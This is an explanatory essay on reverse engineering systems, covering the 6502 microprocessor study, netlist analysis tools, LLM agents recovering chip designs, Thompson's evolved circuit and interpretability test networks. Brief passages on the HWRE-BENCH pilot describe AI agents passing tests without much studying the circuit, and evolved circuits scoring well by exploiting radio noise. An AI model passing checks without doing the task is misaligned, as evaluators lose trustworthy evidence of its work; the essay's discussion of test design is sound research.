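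They used three games, *Space Invaders*, *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each, producing more than 250 frames of video per game. Nobody played the games, because the simulator ran too slowly and no one had yet reconstructed the hardware that handles the joystick, so the chip only started each game and drew the picture.

### What a good answer looks like

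Computer science undergraduates learn how a processor works, so Jonas and Kording knew what they were hoping to find. A processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into electrical signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the signals connect two registers (small stores that hold one byte each) to the arithmetic logic unit. The unit adds the numbers and stores the result. A later instruction may copy the result back to memory.

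Each of these modules contains simpler modules. The arithmetic unit contains a byte adder, which consists of one-bit adders. A one-bit adder that receives 1 and 1 gives 0 and carries 1, just as someone adding 5 and 5 on paper writes 0 and carries 1. The one-bit adder consists of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. A gate consists of a few transistors.

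This description ignores almost everything that individual transistors do. The simulator already provides a far more complete record, with every transistor's state at every moment, but nobody would call that an explanation. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* prompted later researchers to ask what an explanation has to add. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) says that an explanation should summarise the computation, so it must be economical as well as faithful. The simulator does not meet that standard because it is faithful but not economical.

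### Sorting transistors by their wiring

Jonas and Kording had already analysed part of the chip's wiring in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), which presents an algorithm that sorts the parts of a network into types by what they connect to and over what distance. They designed it for neurons but also tried it on the region of the 6502 that holds the registers X, Y and S. One type it found consists of transistors that store a bit between ticks of the chip's clock. Two others consist mostly of transistors in inverters, circuits that turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Another controls whether the three registers read from or write to a set of shared wires.

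In 2014, Jonas and Kording counted the transistor types their method found as a success because a chip designer would recognise them. In 2017, they called the result "superficially impressive" but said it brought them nowhere near an understanding of the processor. They noted that the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, so the "types" reflect a mixture of local and wider circuit patterns.

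The harsher verdict seems a little too harsh. The algorithm used only positions and connections, yet it separated transistors that do different jobs, which is a real step from structure towards function. But the groups it produced were unlabelled. The researchers knew that one group stored bits because they had the chip's original schematics, which neuroscientists don't have for a brain. Even with the labels, a list of storage transistors and inverters does not explain how the chip adds two numbers.

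### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording then performed lesion experiments, disabling each transistor in turn and checking whether the chip could still start each game and draw its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

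The 186 transistors in the second row are easy to misinterpret. Every transistor in the 6502 belongs to some general-purpose circuit, such as an adder, and the chip's designers finished it years before anyone wrote *Donkey Kong*. It would therefore be absurd to call one a Donkey Kong transistor, though a researcher might do so after finding that a lesion stops that game and leaves the other two running.

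A single NAND gate shows how the illusion arises. In a simple design, two transistors are connected in series between the gate's output and ground, and each input controls one of them. The output drops to 0 only when both are on. Jonas and Kording "lesioned" a transistor by forcing it permanently on. The table shows what this does to the gate, and what forcing the transistor off would do instead.

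| Input A | Input B | Healthy gate | A's transistor stuck on | A's transistor stuck off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With A's transistor stuck on, the gate gives a wrong answer only when A is 0 and B is 1. Suppose only *Donkey Kong*, of the three games, produces this combination during start-up at a moment when the answer matters. The lesion will then stop only *Donkey Kong*, although the transistor has no special connection with the game. A fourth game that produced the same combination might fail too. Some of the 1,565 transistors whose lesions appeared harmless may, like unit B in the absolute-value network, matter only in situations that nobody tested.

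In the draft they posted online under the same title, Jonas and Kording (2016) called it tempting to conclude that such transistors are "uniquely responsible" for a game. In the published version, they changed this to "uniquely necessary". The change matters because the experiment shows that *Donkey Kong* cannot start without the transistor and that the other two games can, but not what the transistor does. They thought lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation, because a failure would then have pointed to the circuit for that operation.

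### Recordings that look like a brain's

Neurons communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes, and many neuroscience methods analyze the times of these spikes. To apply these methods to the microprocessor, Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on. They admit that this conversion is somewhat artificial, but add that treating a neuron's activity as a series of spikes also leaves things out. When plotted side by side, the transistors' spikes look very similar to those of neurons.

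A common next step is to plot how often a neuron fires against some property of what the animal sees, which gives a tuning curve. For example, a neuron in the visual system might fire most for edges at a particular angle. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's switching rate during *Space Invaders* against the brightness of the pixel the console had drawn most recently. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some had curves with a single peak, and a neuron with such a curve would look like a detector for the brightness at that peak.

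They displayed five of these transistors, knowing that none directly controls how bright a pixel is. They guess that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. If the program runs one routine while the screen is dark and another once it has started drawing, any transistor that is more active during the first routine will appear tuned to darkness. The same confusion can arise in a brain, where a neuron may be tuned to a variable because it computes that variable, supplies information for the computation, or receives the result.

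They then looked at 64 transistors together over the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the transistors act independently. But when the researchers shuffled the data to simulate independent transistors, the distribution of how many switched at once was very different from the one in the real data. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in neurons, with weak correlations between pairs and strong coordination across the group.

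Weak correlations between pairs of units can produce large variations in how many switch at once, because small correlations add up. In a hypothetical group of 64 units with the same switching rate and a correlation of 0.02 between every pair, the variance of the number switching at once is 1 + 63 × 0.02 = 2.26 times what it would be if the units were independent. Many kinds of wiring could produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence for any particular kind.

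Electrodes in a brain often pick up the combined activity of many neurons near the tip. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of neighbouring transistors during *Donkey Kong* and smoothed the result. The averages looked much like brain signals. Different regions of the chip had different rhythms, and signal strength roughly followed a power law, falling by about the same factor with each doubling of frequency. Many neuroscientists read a power law in brain activity as a sign that the brain keeps itself near a tipping point between order and disorder, and some think regional rhythms help areas communicate.

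Both readings would be wrong for the chip, because its rhythms are side effects of repetitive computation and carry no messages between regions. Jonas and Kording had expected the chip's activity to cluster around a few frequencies and were surprised when it didn't. With one kind of transistor, the chip produced a range of frequencies similar in richness to a brain's, which researchers often take as a clue to the variety of the brain's chemical and electrical processes.

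### Guessing which part drives which

Researchers can also use regional recordings to estimate which regions influence others, and a popular method for this is Granger causality. Region X "Granger-causes" region Y if X's past activity improves a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past. This improvement doesn't prove that X influences Y. If an unrecorded third region sends a pulse to X and slightly later to Y, X's past will help predict Y even though no signal passes between them.

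Jonas and Kording applied the method to five regions: two parts of the decoder, the status bits (which record facts such as whether the last result was zero), some of the registers, and the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. It correctly detected the decoder's influence on the status bits and the registers' influence on the accumulator. But during *Donkey Kong* it also indicated communication between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently, and during *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

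This score has some value, since a few correct arrows could suggest where to experiment next. But the correct and incorrect arrows look alike, and Jonas and Kording could tell them apart only because they had the ground truth. A neuroscientist with the same kind of diagram of a brain would need another way to decide which arrows to believe. Even a perfect diagram would show only that the registers affect the accumulator, and would not suggest that the chip might be adding.

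The last method uses all 3,510 transistors at once. Researchers who record from thousands of neurons often look for a few underlying signals that account for most of the activity. Jonas and Kording did this with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared signals, with no negative values. They chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results. For the 100,000 time steps they analysed, this replaces 351 million numbers with about 620,000.

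They compared the six signals with 25 known signals inside the chip. Two of the six matched the two alternating phases of the clock that synchronizes the chip's operations. A third matched the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

This was the closest they came to a discovery. Both signals are real, and the chip cannot work without them. But the clock ticks the same way whatever the chip is computing, so finding it reveals almost nothing about the computation. Yet researchers who find a match like this in a brain usually conclude that the brain "cares about" the variable. The researchers studying the chip also had a list of 25 signals whose purposes they knew, whereas someone studying a brain has to guess what to compare the components with.

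Jonas and Kording suggest some reasons for the limited result. The games used only a small part of what the chip can do. The method did not look for modules inside modules. It can also capture only relationships that are weighted sums, and much of what a chip does takes another form. For example, in the simplest one-bit adder, the sum bit is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and no weighted sum of the inputs can produce that output.

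### How much this says about brains

Neuroscientists were divided over the paper. Jonas told Science News that when he presented the work at an MIT workshop, some people said they had thought of the same experiment years earlier but never done it, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor said the paper put into words what most thoughtful people already believed, and Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading".

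Standard neuroscience methods applied to the chip produced tuning curves, rhythms and shared signals that looked like those from brains, but they did not explain how the chip works. So a neuroscientist who finds such patterns in a brain cannot take them as a sign that an explanation is close. This part of the result does not depend on brains resembling chips, because it concerns only what the methods can produce.

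*Testing our tools* (2016), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, uses the same likeness to challenge a common argument that brains cannot be classical computers because recordings from them look nothing like a computer. That argument is weak if an ordinary digital chip also gives brain-like recordings. This is a fair point, but it doesn't support the opposite view, because data that cannot distinguish a chip from a brain are not evidence that the brain is a chip.

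Jonas and Kording also make a bolder claim, that these methods may fail to explain the brain however much data neuroscientists collect. This claim does depend on the comparison between the chip and the brain, because it holds only if brains are at least as hard for the methods as the chip was. Sejnowski's objections are relevant to that condition.

Sejnowski points out that brains are variable, while a computer responds to the same situation in the same way every time, and that brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. Both differences are real, but they mostly strengthen Jonas and Kording's argument. Random variation makes patterns harder to find, and spare circuits make lesions harder to interpret because they may compensate for the damaged part. The methods revealed little about how the chip works even though it had neither problem.

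His stronger objection is that evolution has made brains highly specialised. Some brain regions are devoted to particular tasks, such as recognising an angry face, and a lesion or a tuning curve could reveal a lot about such a region. Jonas and Kording concede that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the processor, but reply that this specialisation may be partly an illusion, because neurons within a single brain area often respond in very different ways. How much the methods can reveal may therefore vary between brain areas, and an experiment on a chip cannot determine whether it does.

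Lesions in animals can also have subtler effects than those on the chip. Tyler Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes work by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues on young zebrafish, which swim to hold their position when stripes moving below them create the impression of a current. The team destroyed small groups of neurons with a laser. Some of the fish swam less vigorously afterwards, but damage to one area thought to be important for swimming made fish swim more often. Benster contrasts such adjustments with the chip, which either runs or crashes. Some of this contrast comes from the way Jonas and Kording scored their lesions, because a lesion that scrambled the picture without preventing the first frame would have counted as harmless. Benster agrees that lesions across a whole chip would not show how it works.

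In Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment* (2017), Sejnowski proposed reversing the experiment by testing a brain with a tool engineers use on chips. He argued that a logic analyser, which records digital signals, would be useless because a brain is not digital, and that different kinds of computer need different methods. He is surely right about logic analysers, but they rely on the known fact that a chip's signals are either 0 or 1. To defend the neuroscience methods in the same way, someone would have to identify the fact about brains that makes those methods work on them. Specialisation is the best candidate so far.

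### Where the program is

The processor is also an odd subject for this experiment because most of what distinguishes *Donkey Kong* from *Pitfall* isn't in it. Each game is a program held in memory outside the processor, and the same transistors run them all. Someone who examined only the processor couldn't explain why the gorilla in *Donkey Kong* throws barrels, even with perfect methods. Jonas and Kording instead wanted to know how the processor computes, and they judged each method by whether it found registers and adders. But they used the games to divide up the chip's behaviour, and the processor's circuits aren't organised by game.

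Sejnowski says that in the brain "the software is the hardware", because what an animal has learned is stored in the connections between its neurons. A trained network is closer to a brain in this respect, so removing a unit is more like deleting lines from the game's program than like breaking a transistor. A unit that serves one task and no other would not be absurd in a network, although a lesion alone would still be weak evidence for it. (*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes putting neuroscience's methods through similar trials on networks.)

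Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, argues, contrary to Sejnowski, that whole organisms do separate software from hardware, with the genome as the software. He imagines aliens who understand a smartphone's electronics perfectly but don't know why its keyboard begins with the letters QWERTY. One of them works it out by comparing phones with different keyboards and then coming across old typewriters in an antique shop.

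Jonas and Kording asked no historical questions, so the story does not weaken their experiment. It does illustrate that full access to a system cannot replace evidence about its history.

### Better experiments, or a better guess

The experiment itself has several weaknesses. One is that it lesioned transistors by forcing them on, whereas a neuroscientist's lesion usually silences cells, which is closer to forcing a transistor off. In the NAND gate above, a transistor stuck on causes errors for different inputs than one stuck off, so forcing transistors off might have picked out a different set of "Donkey Kong transistors". The totals might also have changed, but there is no reason to think the new list would have been easier to interpret.

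The narrow choice of behaviour is a more serious weakness. The chip only started games, and starting a game uses many circuits at once. Neuroscientists work hard to design tasks that isolate one ability, and Jonas and Kording could have written short programs that only added numbers. They chose not to because biologists have no such control over an animal. This is reasonable if the aim is to imitate neuroscience, where even a simple task involves attention, perception and movement together. But it means they tested the methods under a restriction that does not apply to chips, or to artificial networks, whose users can give them any input.

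In Benster's sketch, a researcher without the restriction could start by varying the voltages on one transistor and seeing how it responds. The researcher could then do the same with a few connected transistors to work out which gate they form, and go on to small circuits such as an adder, setting the inputs and reading the outputs each time. Combined with the netlist, which lists how the pieces connect, these results might build up to the description an engineer would give. This approach depends on knowing where one circuit ends and the next begins. Nobody knows how to draw those boundaries in a brain, or whether a brain has modules inside modules.

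Jonas and Kording also lacked a hypothesis, which may have limited them more than any of the technical choices. Alon's team was testing a model's predictions when they changed the amount of CheR in bacteria, but the 3,510 lesions on the chip tested no model. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a correct idea about the chip's structure would have been fairly easy to test, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any. They had full access to the chip and plenty of data, but still didn't arrive at such an idea. They worry that the brain may be too complicated for anyone to guess its structure in this way.

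Jonas and Kording name other things that would have helped, including control over the exact code the chip was running and analysis methods that look for modules within modules or combine data from several processors. The 2016 draft lacks this passage and the published paper's closing concession that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor but would not do so with their current approaches. The concession is needed because the title invites readers to conclude that neuroscience as a whole failed on the chip. Jonas and Kording tried seven kinds of analysis, most of them long established, on three games running without a player. Their failure does not show that every method would fail, and engineers using other methods do work back from photographs of a chip to its gates and modules.

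## Chips read by engineers and AI agents, and a chip configured by evolution

Engineers who reverse engineer chips often start with the same kind of netlist that Jonas and Kording had for the 6502, but they search it for particular things. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on the subject and divides the analysis of a netlist into four steps. The analyst splits the "sea of gates" into groups, identifies what each group does, pieces together the algorithm the groups carry out, and works out what that algorithm is for.

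### Finding an adder among thousands of gates

Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, automated much of the first two steps. Their program searches for small circuits that designers repeat once for every bit of a number. In an adder, for example, each one-bit adder takes the two bits being added and the carry from the previous position. It passes a carry of 1 to the next one-bit adder when at least two of these three inputs are 1.

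Designers can build this function from different gates. One version computes (*a* AND *b*) OR (*b* AND *c*) OR (*c* AND *a*). Another computes (*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND (*a* XOR *b*)), where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Both give the same output for all eight combinations of inputs. The program therefore compares what the gates compute rather than how they are arranged. For each gate, it lists the sets of up to six signals that fully determine the gate's output, and checks whether the resulting function is in a library of known functions.

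A single match could be a coincidence, so the program looks for matches that feed into one another. A long chain of carries is hard to explain as anything but an adder or a subtractor. The program found 37 of them in a floating-point unit. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) describes analysts who similarly found the arithmetic circuits in another netlist by scanning for connected carry gates.

The program finds counters by picking out candidates from the wiring and then checking their logic. In a binary counter, each bit flips only when all the lower bits are 1, as the leftmost bit does when 011 becomes 100. Each bit must therefore receive signals from all the lower ones. The program looks for sets of storage elements connected this way because there are too many sets to check them all. One small processor in the tests had 243 storage elements, which form about 10^73 sets.

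A solver then checks whether the logic between the storage elements follows the counting rule. It searches for an input that breaks the rule, and if it proves that none exists, the identification holds for every input.

A similar method can identify a circuit that does different jobs at different times. The program uses a solver to check whether some setting of the control wires makes a region of the chip add correctly for every pair of numbers, then whether another setting makes it subtract, and so on. In a microcontroller, this method found a unit that adds, subtracts, rotates and negates 8-bit numbers. Jonas and Kording had hoped to find this kind of module in the 6502.

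Across eight test circuits, the program identified the function of 45 to 93 per cent of the gates. On a much larger design, with more than 375,000 elements, it covered 68 per cent of the gates left after simplification.

### Why it helps to know the parts

These methods work mainly because engineers know which parts to expect. A circuit with three inputs has eight possible input combinations, so it could compute any of 2^8 = 256 functions. With six inputs, there are 2^64 possible functions, or about 18 billion billion. Every group of gates computes one of these functions, and a solver can't determine which ones are worth naming. Designers reuse a few functions, and the library lists those.

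Subramanyan and colleagues also concentrated on the circuits that store and process data, because these have a regular structure. The circuits that control them vary more from chip to chip, so a library is less useful there. People can also reverse engineer circuits without a program. *ISCAS High-Level Models* describes how Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes recovered the designs behind a popular set of test circuits and divided the gates into standard blocks.

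Wrong expectations can mislead an analyst. A controller's next state depends on its current state, so many methods assume that the storage elements holding the state form a small, separate loop with the logic that updates them. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* describes a netlist in which a single web of such loops contained more than 5,000 gates. Karadağ and colleagues complain that many published methods also assume a netlist without errors, which is unrealistic for one recovered from photographs. Only 31 of the 187 papers reported sharing tools or data, and the reviewers could reproduce the key results of seven. The only method they found for the final step, working out what the algorithm is for, was manual analysis by experts.

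### AI agents with a netlist

Language models are trained on many chip designs, so they might recognize circuits without a library. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) removed all the names from netlists and asked models to rewrite the netlists as the compact code that designers use, in which a group of gates might become "counter + 1". Models given the whole netlist at once succeeded at least once in 6 of 21 model-design pairings. Dividing the netlist among several agents raised this to 17.

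They tried five ways of dividing the circuit, and the only one that worked grouped related storage elements with all the logic that determines their next values. Standard methods for splitting a network into clusters also produced smaller pieces, but the agents could not recover the design from them. A good division follows the designer's own units, which an analyst can infer from conventions such as giving all the bits of one number the same control signal.

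A circuit's regularity may matter more than its size. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, recovered a 486-gate memory queue in all ten runs but failed in all ten on a 111-gate controller. A queue repeats the same storage circuit many times, while more of a controller's logic is unique.

Efe and colleagues counted a rewrite as a success only if a solver proved it equivalent to the netlist and it removed more than 60 per cent of the basic logic operators. A copy of the netlist is accurate but removes no operators, so it fails. The criterion therefore requires an explanation to be economical as well as faithful, and it measures economy by the share of operators removed. This measure is imperfect because a long table of answers can also replace many operators without explaining anything.

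### Passing the test without studying the circuit

*HWRE-BENCH* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents tasks that require more than describing a chip. An agent might have to repair a faulty netlist or write the software that operates an undocumented component. Every task must be scored so that an agent that simply returns the netlist gets zero. The chip designs are original, so the agents cannot remember them from training.

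In a pilot, the researchers launched 148 runs with two agents, one using OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol and the other DeepSeek-flash. Of these, 101 were valid, and the rest ended in crashes, technical failures or refusals by a safety filter. In the main task, the agent received the specification of a circuit that routes data between parts of a chip, along with a version containing eight planted defects. It had to write a test that would accept the correct design and reject every defective one. For each defect, it also had to give a sequence of inputs that exposed only that defect. The table shows the results for GPT-6.1-sol.

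| What the agent received | Valid runs passed | Median time (minutes) | Median times it opened the netlist or layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netlist, original instructions | 6 of 9 | 25 | 16 |
| Netlist, reworded instructions | 3 of 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Layout, reworded instructions | 2 of 4 | 37 | 10 |

A layout is the geometric plan of a chip's layers, without a list of connections (a netlist). The agent wrote a program to trace the metal and recover the netlist, which took 16 per cent of its tool calls (the commands it ran).

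The change of wording altered how the agent worked but had no detectable effect on how often it passed. Under the original instructions, the agent used 33 per cent of its tool calls to analyse the structure of the netlist. The new instructions were much shorter, described the circuit as a black box, and explicitly asked for a working model of the correct design. Under these, the share fell to 2 per cent, and the agent instead built the model from the specification and compared its outputs with the circuit's.

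With so few runs, a large change in the pass rate could have gone unnoticed. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 35 to 88 per cent for the original wording and from 23 to 88 per cent for the new one. But even a few successes show that an agent can pass without studying the structure much. In another task, the agent had only a compiled simulation of a different design, with no circuit to read, and it passed 5 of 14 valid runs. Anyone who tests AI agents that interpret neural networks has to allow for the possibility that an agent will pass without studying the network much.

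In a separate case study, Claude Opus 5.5 received only the layout of a circuit with about 1,900 gates. The circuit computes softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions and is common in language models. In under ten minutes, the agent recovered a netlist, corrected a mistake in its extraction, and wrote code that matched the original on every output for more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. Zhou and colleagues say their rules would exclude this task, because a copied netlist would also match the original. The agent also identified the steps of the calculation, including the search for the largest score and the summing of exponentials, which is better evidence of understanding.

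### A circuit that nobody designed

All of these methods rely on designers' habits. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced a circuit without those habits, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997). He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells can be turned into different logic gates with different connections by loading new settings. The circuit was confined to a corner of 10 by 10 cells, with 1,800 bits of settings. It had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

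The task would have been easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided none. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson began with 50 random strings of settings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played the tones, and scored it by how much the average output voltage differed between them. It kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering strings, favouring those with high scores. Then it tested the new generation. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800, the best circuit could tell the tones apart except for some rapid glitches, and the last faults disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson took his final circuit from generation 5,000, after two to three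 weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson performed a kind of lesion experiment. A program forced randomly chosen cells to give a constant output and left them that way if the circuit still worked. Disabling some cells had effects too small to detect one at a time, but disabling them together did noticeable harm. He had to check these cells by watching the output himself. He concluded that the circuit used only 32 cells.

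Some of the cells that mattered had no connection through which they could affect the output. *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997) counts five of these, in addition to the 32, and reports that the circuit stopped working without them. In Thompson's own account, however, disabling one of these cells in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay, while disabling one at the bottom right did severe damage, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that the cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he told Davidson that he had no idea how the circuit worked.

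### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much of how the circuit works. They found that it responds to how long its input stays high, which is 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 microseconds for the high one. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the logic forces the feedback loops in most of the circuit into a fixed state. They could detect no activity anywhere in the circuit until the input dropped. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output settles at the correct level for the length of the pulse.

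Thompson and Layzell got a clue from the first circuit to evolve a response to frequency. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. One part of the final circuit oscillates briefly in a similar way, and the other parts turn the difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the signal path between these parts. In a simulation, changing the delays along this path affected the circuit much like disabling the cells did, so the cells probably adjust the signals' timing.

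They could not establish how the chip retains the length of the pulse while nothing in it appears to change. Neither their full simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips ever worked. Bird and Layzell say in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the timing may depend on parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of parts of a circuit to store charge.

In their own experiment, they used artificial evolution to connect ten transistors into an oscillator with a frequency of 25 kilohertz. Ten of 20 runs succeeded. Some of the other circuits did not oscillate stably themselves but scored well by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The scoring rule had rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, and the radio signals were steady enough to score well during the brief test. Some of the real oscillators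 stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Schultz (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, notes that these engineers ended up unplugging things much as Lazebnik's imaginary biologists did. Once they recognised a radio, they quickly found its parts, just as people find adders in a netlist faster once they know to look for them.

### What designers rule out

Thompson explains that engineers do not normally build circuits like his because, to design one on paper, they would need equations for the electrical behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon. They avoid this by dividing a system into parts they can understand separately, restricting how the parts affect one another, and repeating this at higher levels. These restrictions also help anyone who later works out what the circuit does.

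A clock is one such restriction. In an ordinary digital circuit, small differences in speed between chips do not matter as long as every signal settles before the next tick. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same simple oscillator, which had no clock, onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz. Thompson's circuit could also measure time only by the physical behaviour of its components. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved, but not outside it. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent.

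The evolved circuit was also made of ordinary silicon logic cells, and Thompson could read and change every setting. He had less complete access than Jonas and Kording, because he could not measure the voltages inside the cells directly, and connecting a probe sometimes stopped the circuit from working. The larger difference was that the list of connections in his circuit left out something essential. The 6502's netlist was enough to run its games in a simulator because its designers had made sure that the transistors affected one another only in predictable ways. Two experts could not fully explain the evolved circuit's 32 cells, although a program could identify most of the gates in a conventional design with hundreds of thousands of elements.

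Organisms may depend less on accidental details than this circuit does. Thompson tested each candidate on one corner of one chip in one laboratory, so nothing penalised a circuit for relying on the peculiarities of that corner. *E. coli* has to navigate even though the amounts of its proteins vary from cell to cell. Thompson proposed exposing circuits to similar variation by scoring each one on about ten chips at different temperatures.

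Analysts of trained neural networks also have no library of expected components. But a network runs as a program on a digital computer, and its units affect one another only through the program's arithmetic, so an analyst who has the program and the weights does not have to worry about a hidden influence like that of Thompson's unconnected cells.

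## Neural networks built as tests of interpretability methods

Jonas and Kording could check their results against the known design of the 6502, but an analyst who has all of a trained network's weights has no such description to check against. AI researchers therefore build some networks specifically to test their methods. In some of these, the researchers chose the algorithm, so they can check whether a method finds it. Others have random weights and have learned nothing, so any learned algorithm that a method finds in them is a false positive. Biologists can rarely run either control, because they can't build a nervous system to a chosen design, or scramble one and keep it working.

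### Turning a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Its layers read these lists and add to their values. Attention heads move information between tokens' lists, while blocks of ordinary units, called MLPs, work on each token separately.

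The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to MLPs and attention heads. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. It marks every x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, which an MLP can do. Then it averages the marks up to the current position, which an attention head can do.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
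| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction of x so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler works out which steps depend on which and what values each step can produce. It builds an MLP or an attention head for each step from a library of hand-made parts, arranges them in layers so that every step comes after the steps it depends on, and writes out the weights. Each variable gets its own place in the list of numbers, which in the finished network has 14 entries per token. Twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

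This is much tidier than a trained network, and most of the weights are zero. To make their networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained them to compress the list into fewer numbers. Six were enough for the x-counting network. The compression removed unneeded information about tokens other than x and made some of the remaining variables overlap. This overlap is an example of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

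A compiled network that sorts numbers had a separate slot for each position a number might move to. After compression, the network seemed to store the position as a single quantity instead. It still sorted almost perfectly, but it no longer followed the original program exactly, so the program no longer provided the ground truth that had made the network useful for testing interpretability methods.

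### Training a network to follow a known program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found a better way to make such networks realistic. They assign each step of a program to a part of a new network, then train the network while copying activations between runs on different inputs. Suppose the program triples a number and adds 2. An input of 1 gives 5. With an input of 4, the tripling step gives 12, and copying that 12 into the run on 1 changes the program's answer to 14. The training penalises the network unless copying activations from its run on 4 into its run on 1, in the part assigned to tripling, also changes its answer from 5 to 14.

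An earlier version of this training left out the parts that had no assigned step, so two of those parts could affect the output in ways that cancelled out without being penalised. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap activations in these parts too, and penalise any change in the output. They trained their main networks until the networks passed every swap test on a separate set of inputs. All but one of the 86 networks in the collection follow compiled programs. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights have a similar spread to those of an ordinarily trained network.

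When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, parts of the network outside the known circuit also affected the output. They say this may mean that the known circuits, which serve as the ground truth, are not entirely accurate, although many researchers distrust zeroing anyway. The training only teaches a network to follow its program when activations are swapped.

### Scores on known circuits

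Most circuit-finding methods score each connection between components by how likely it is to belong to the circuit. Researchers often grade these methods by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a random connection from the true circuit outranks a random one from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of their networks. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output, did significantly better than three of the others. One of those three was edge attribution patching (EAP), a shortcut that uses the network's gradients (how steeply the output changes with small changes inside the network) to estimate the effects of all the removals. EAP-IG, a refinement that averages gradients over several points, did not differ significantly from ACDC.

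The latest scores come from *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026), which tested two new methods on 16 networks of this kind. One method trains a new, small scoring network for each case and had a median AUROC of 0.950. The other learns from 25 networks with known circuits, then predicts the circuits of networks it has not seen. It had a median of 0.946. Tan and colleagues also reran the older methods and describe the new ones only as competitive with them.

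When the circuit is small, a method can score 0.95 and still rank many wrong connections above the right ones. If 10 of a network's 1,000 connections form the circuit, about 50 wrong connections will on average rank above each right one.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no interventions. It records activations and predicts each component's activity from as few earlier components as possible. On InterpBench it was about as accurate as EAP and EAP-IG and needed much less computation. Granger causality, which also relies on recordings alone, inferred some false causal links on the 6502. Yin and colleagues have the advantage of knowing the order of the layers, and therefore the direction in which any influence can run.

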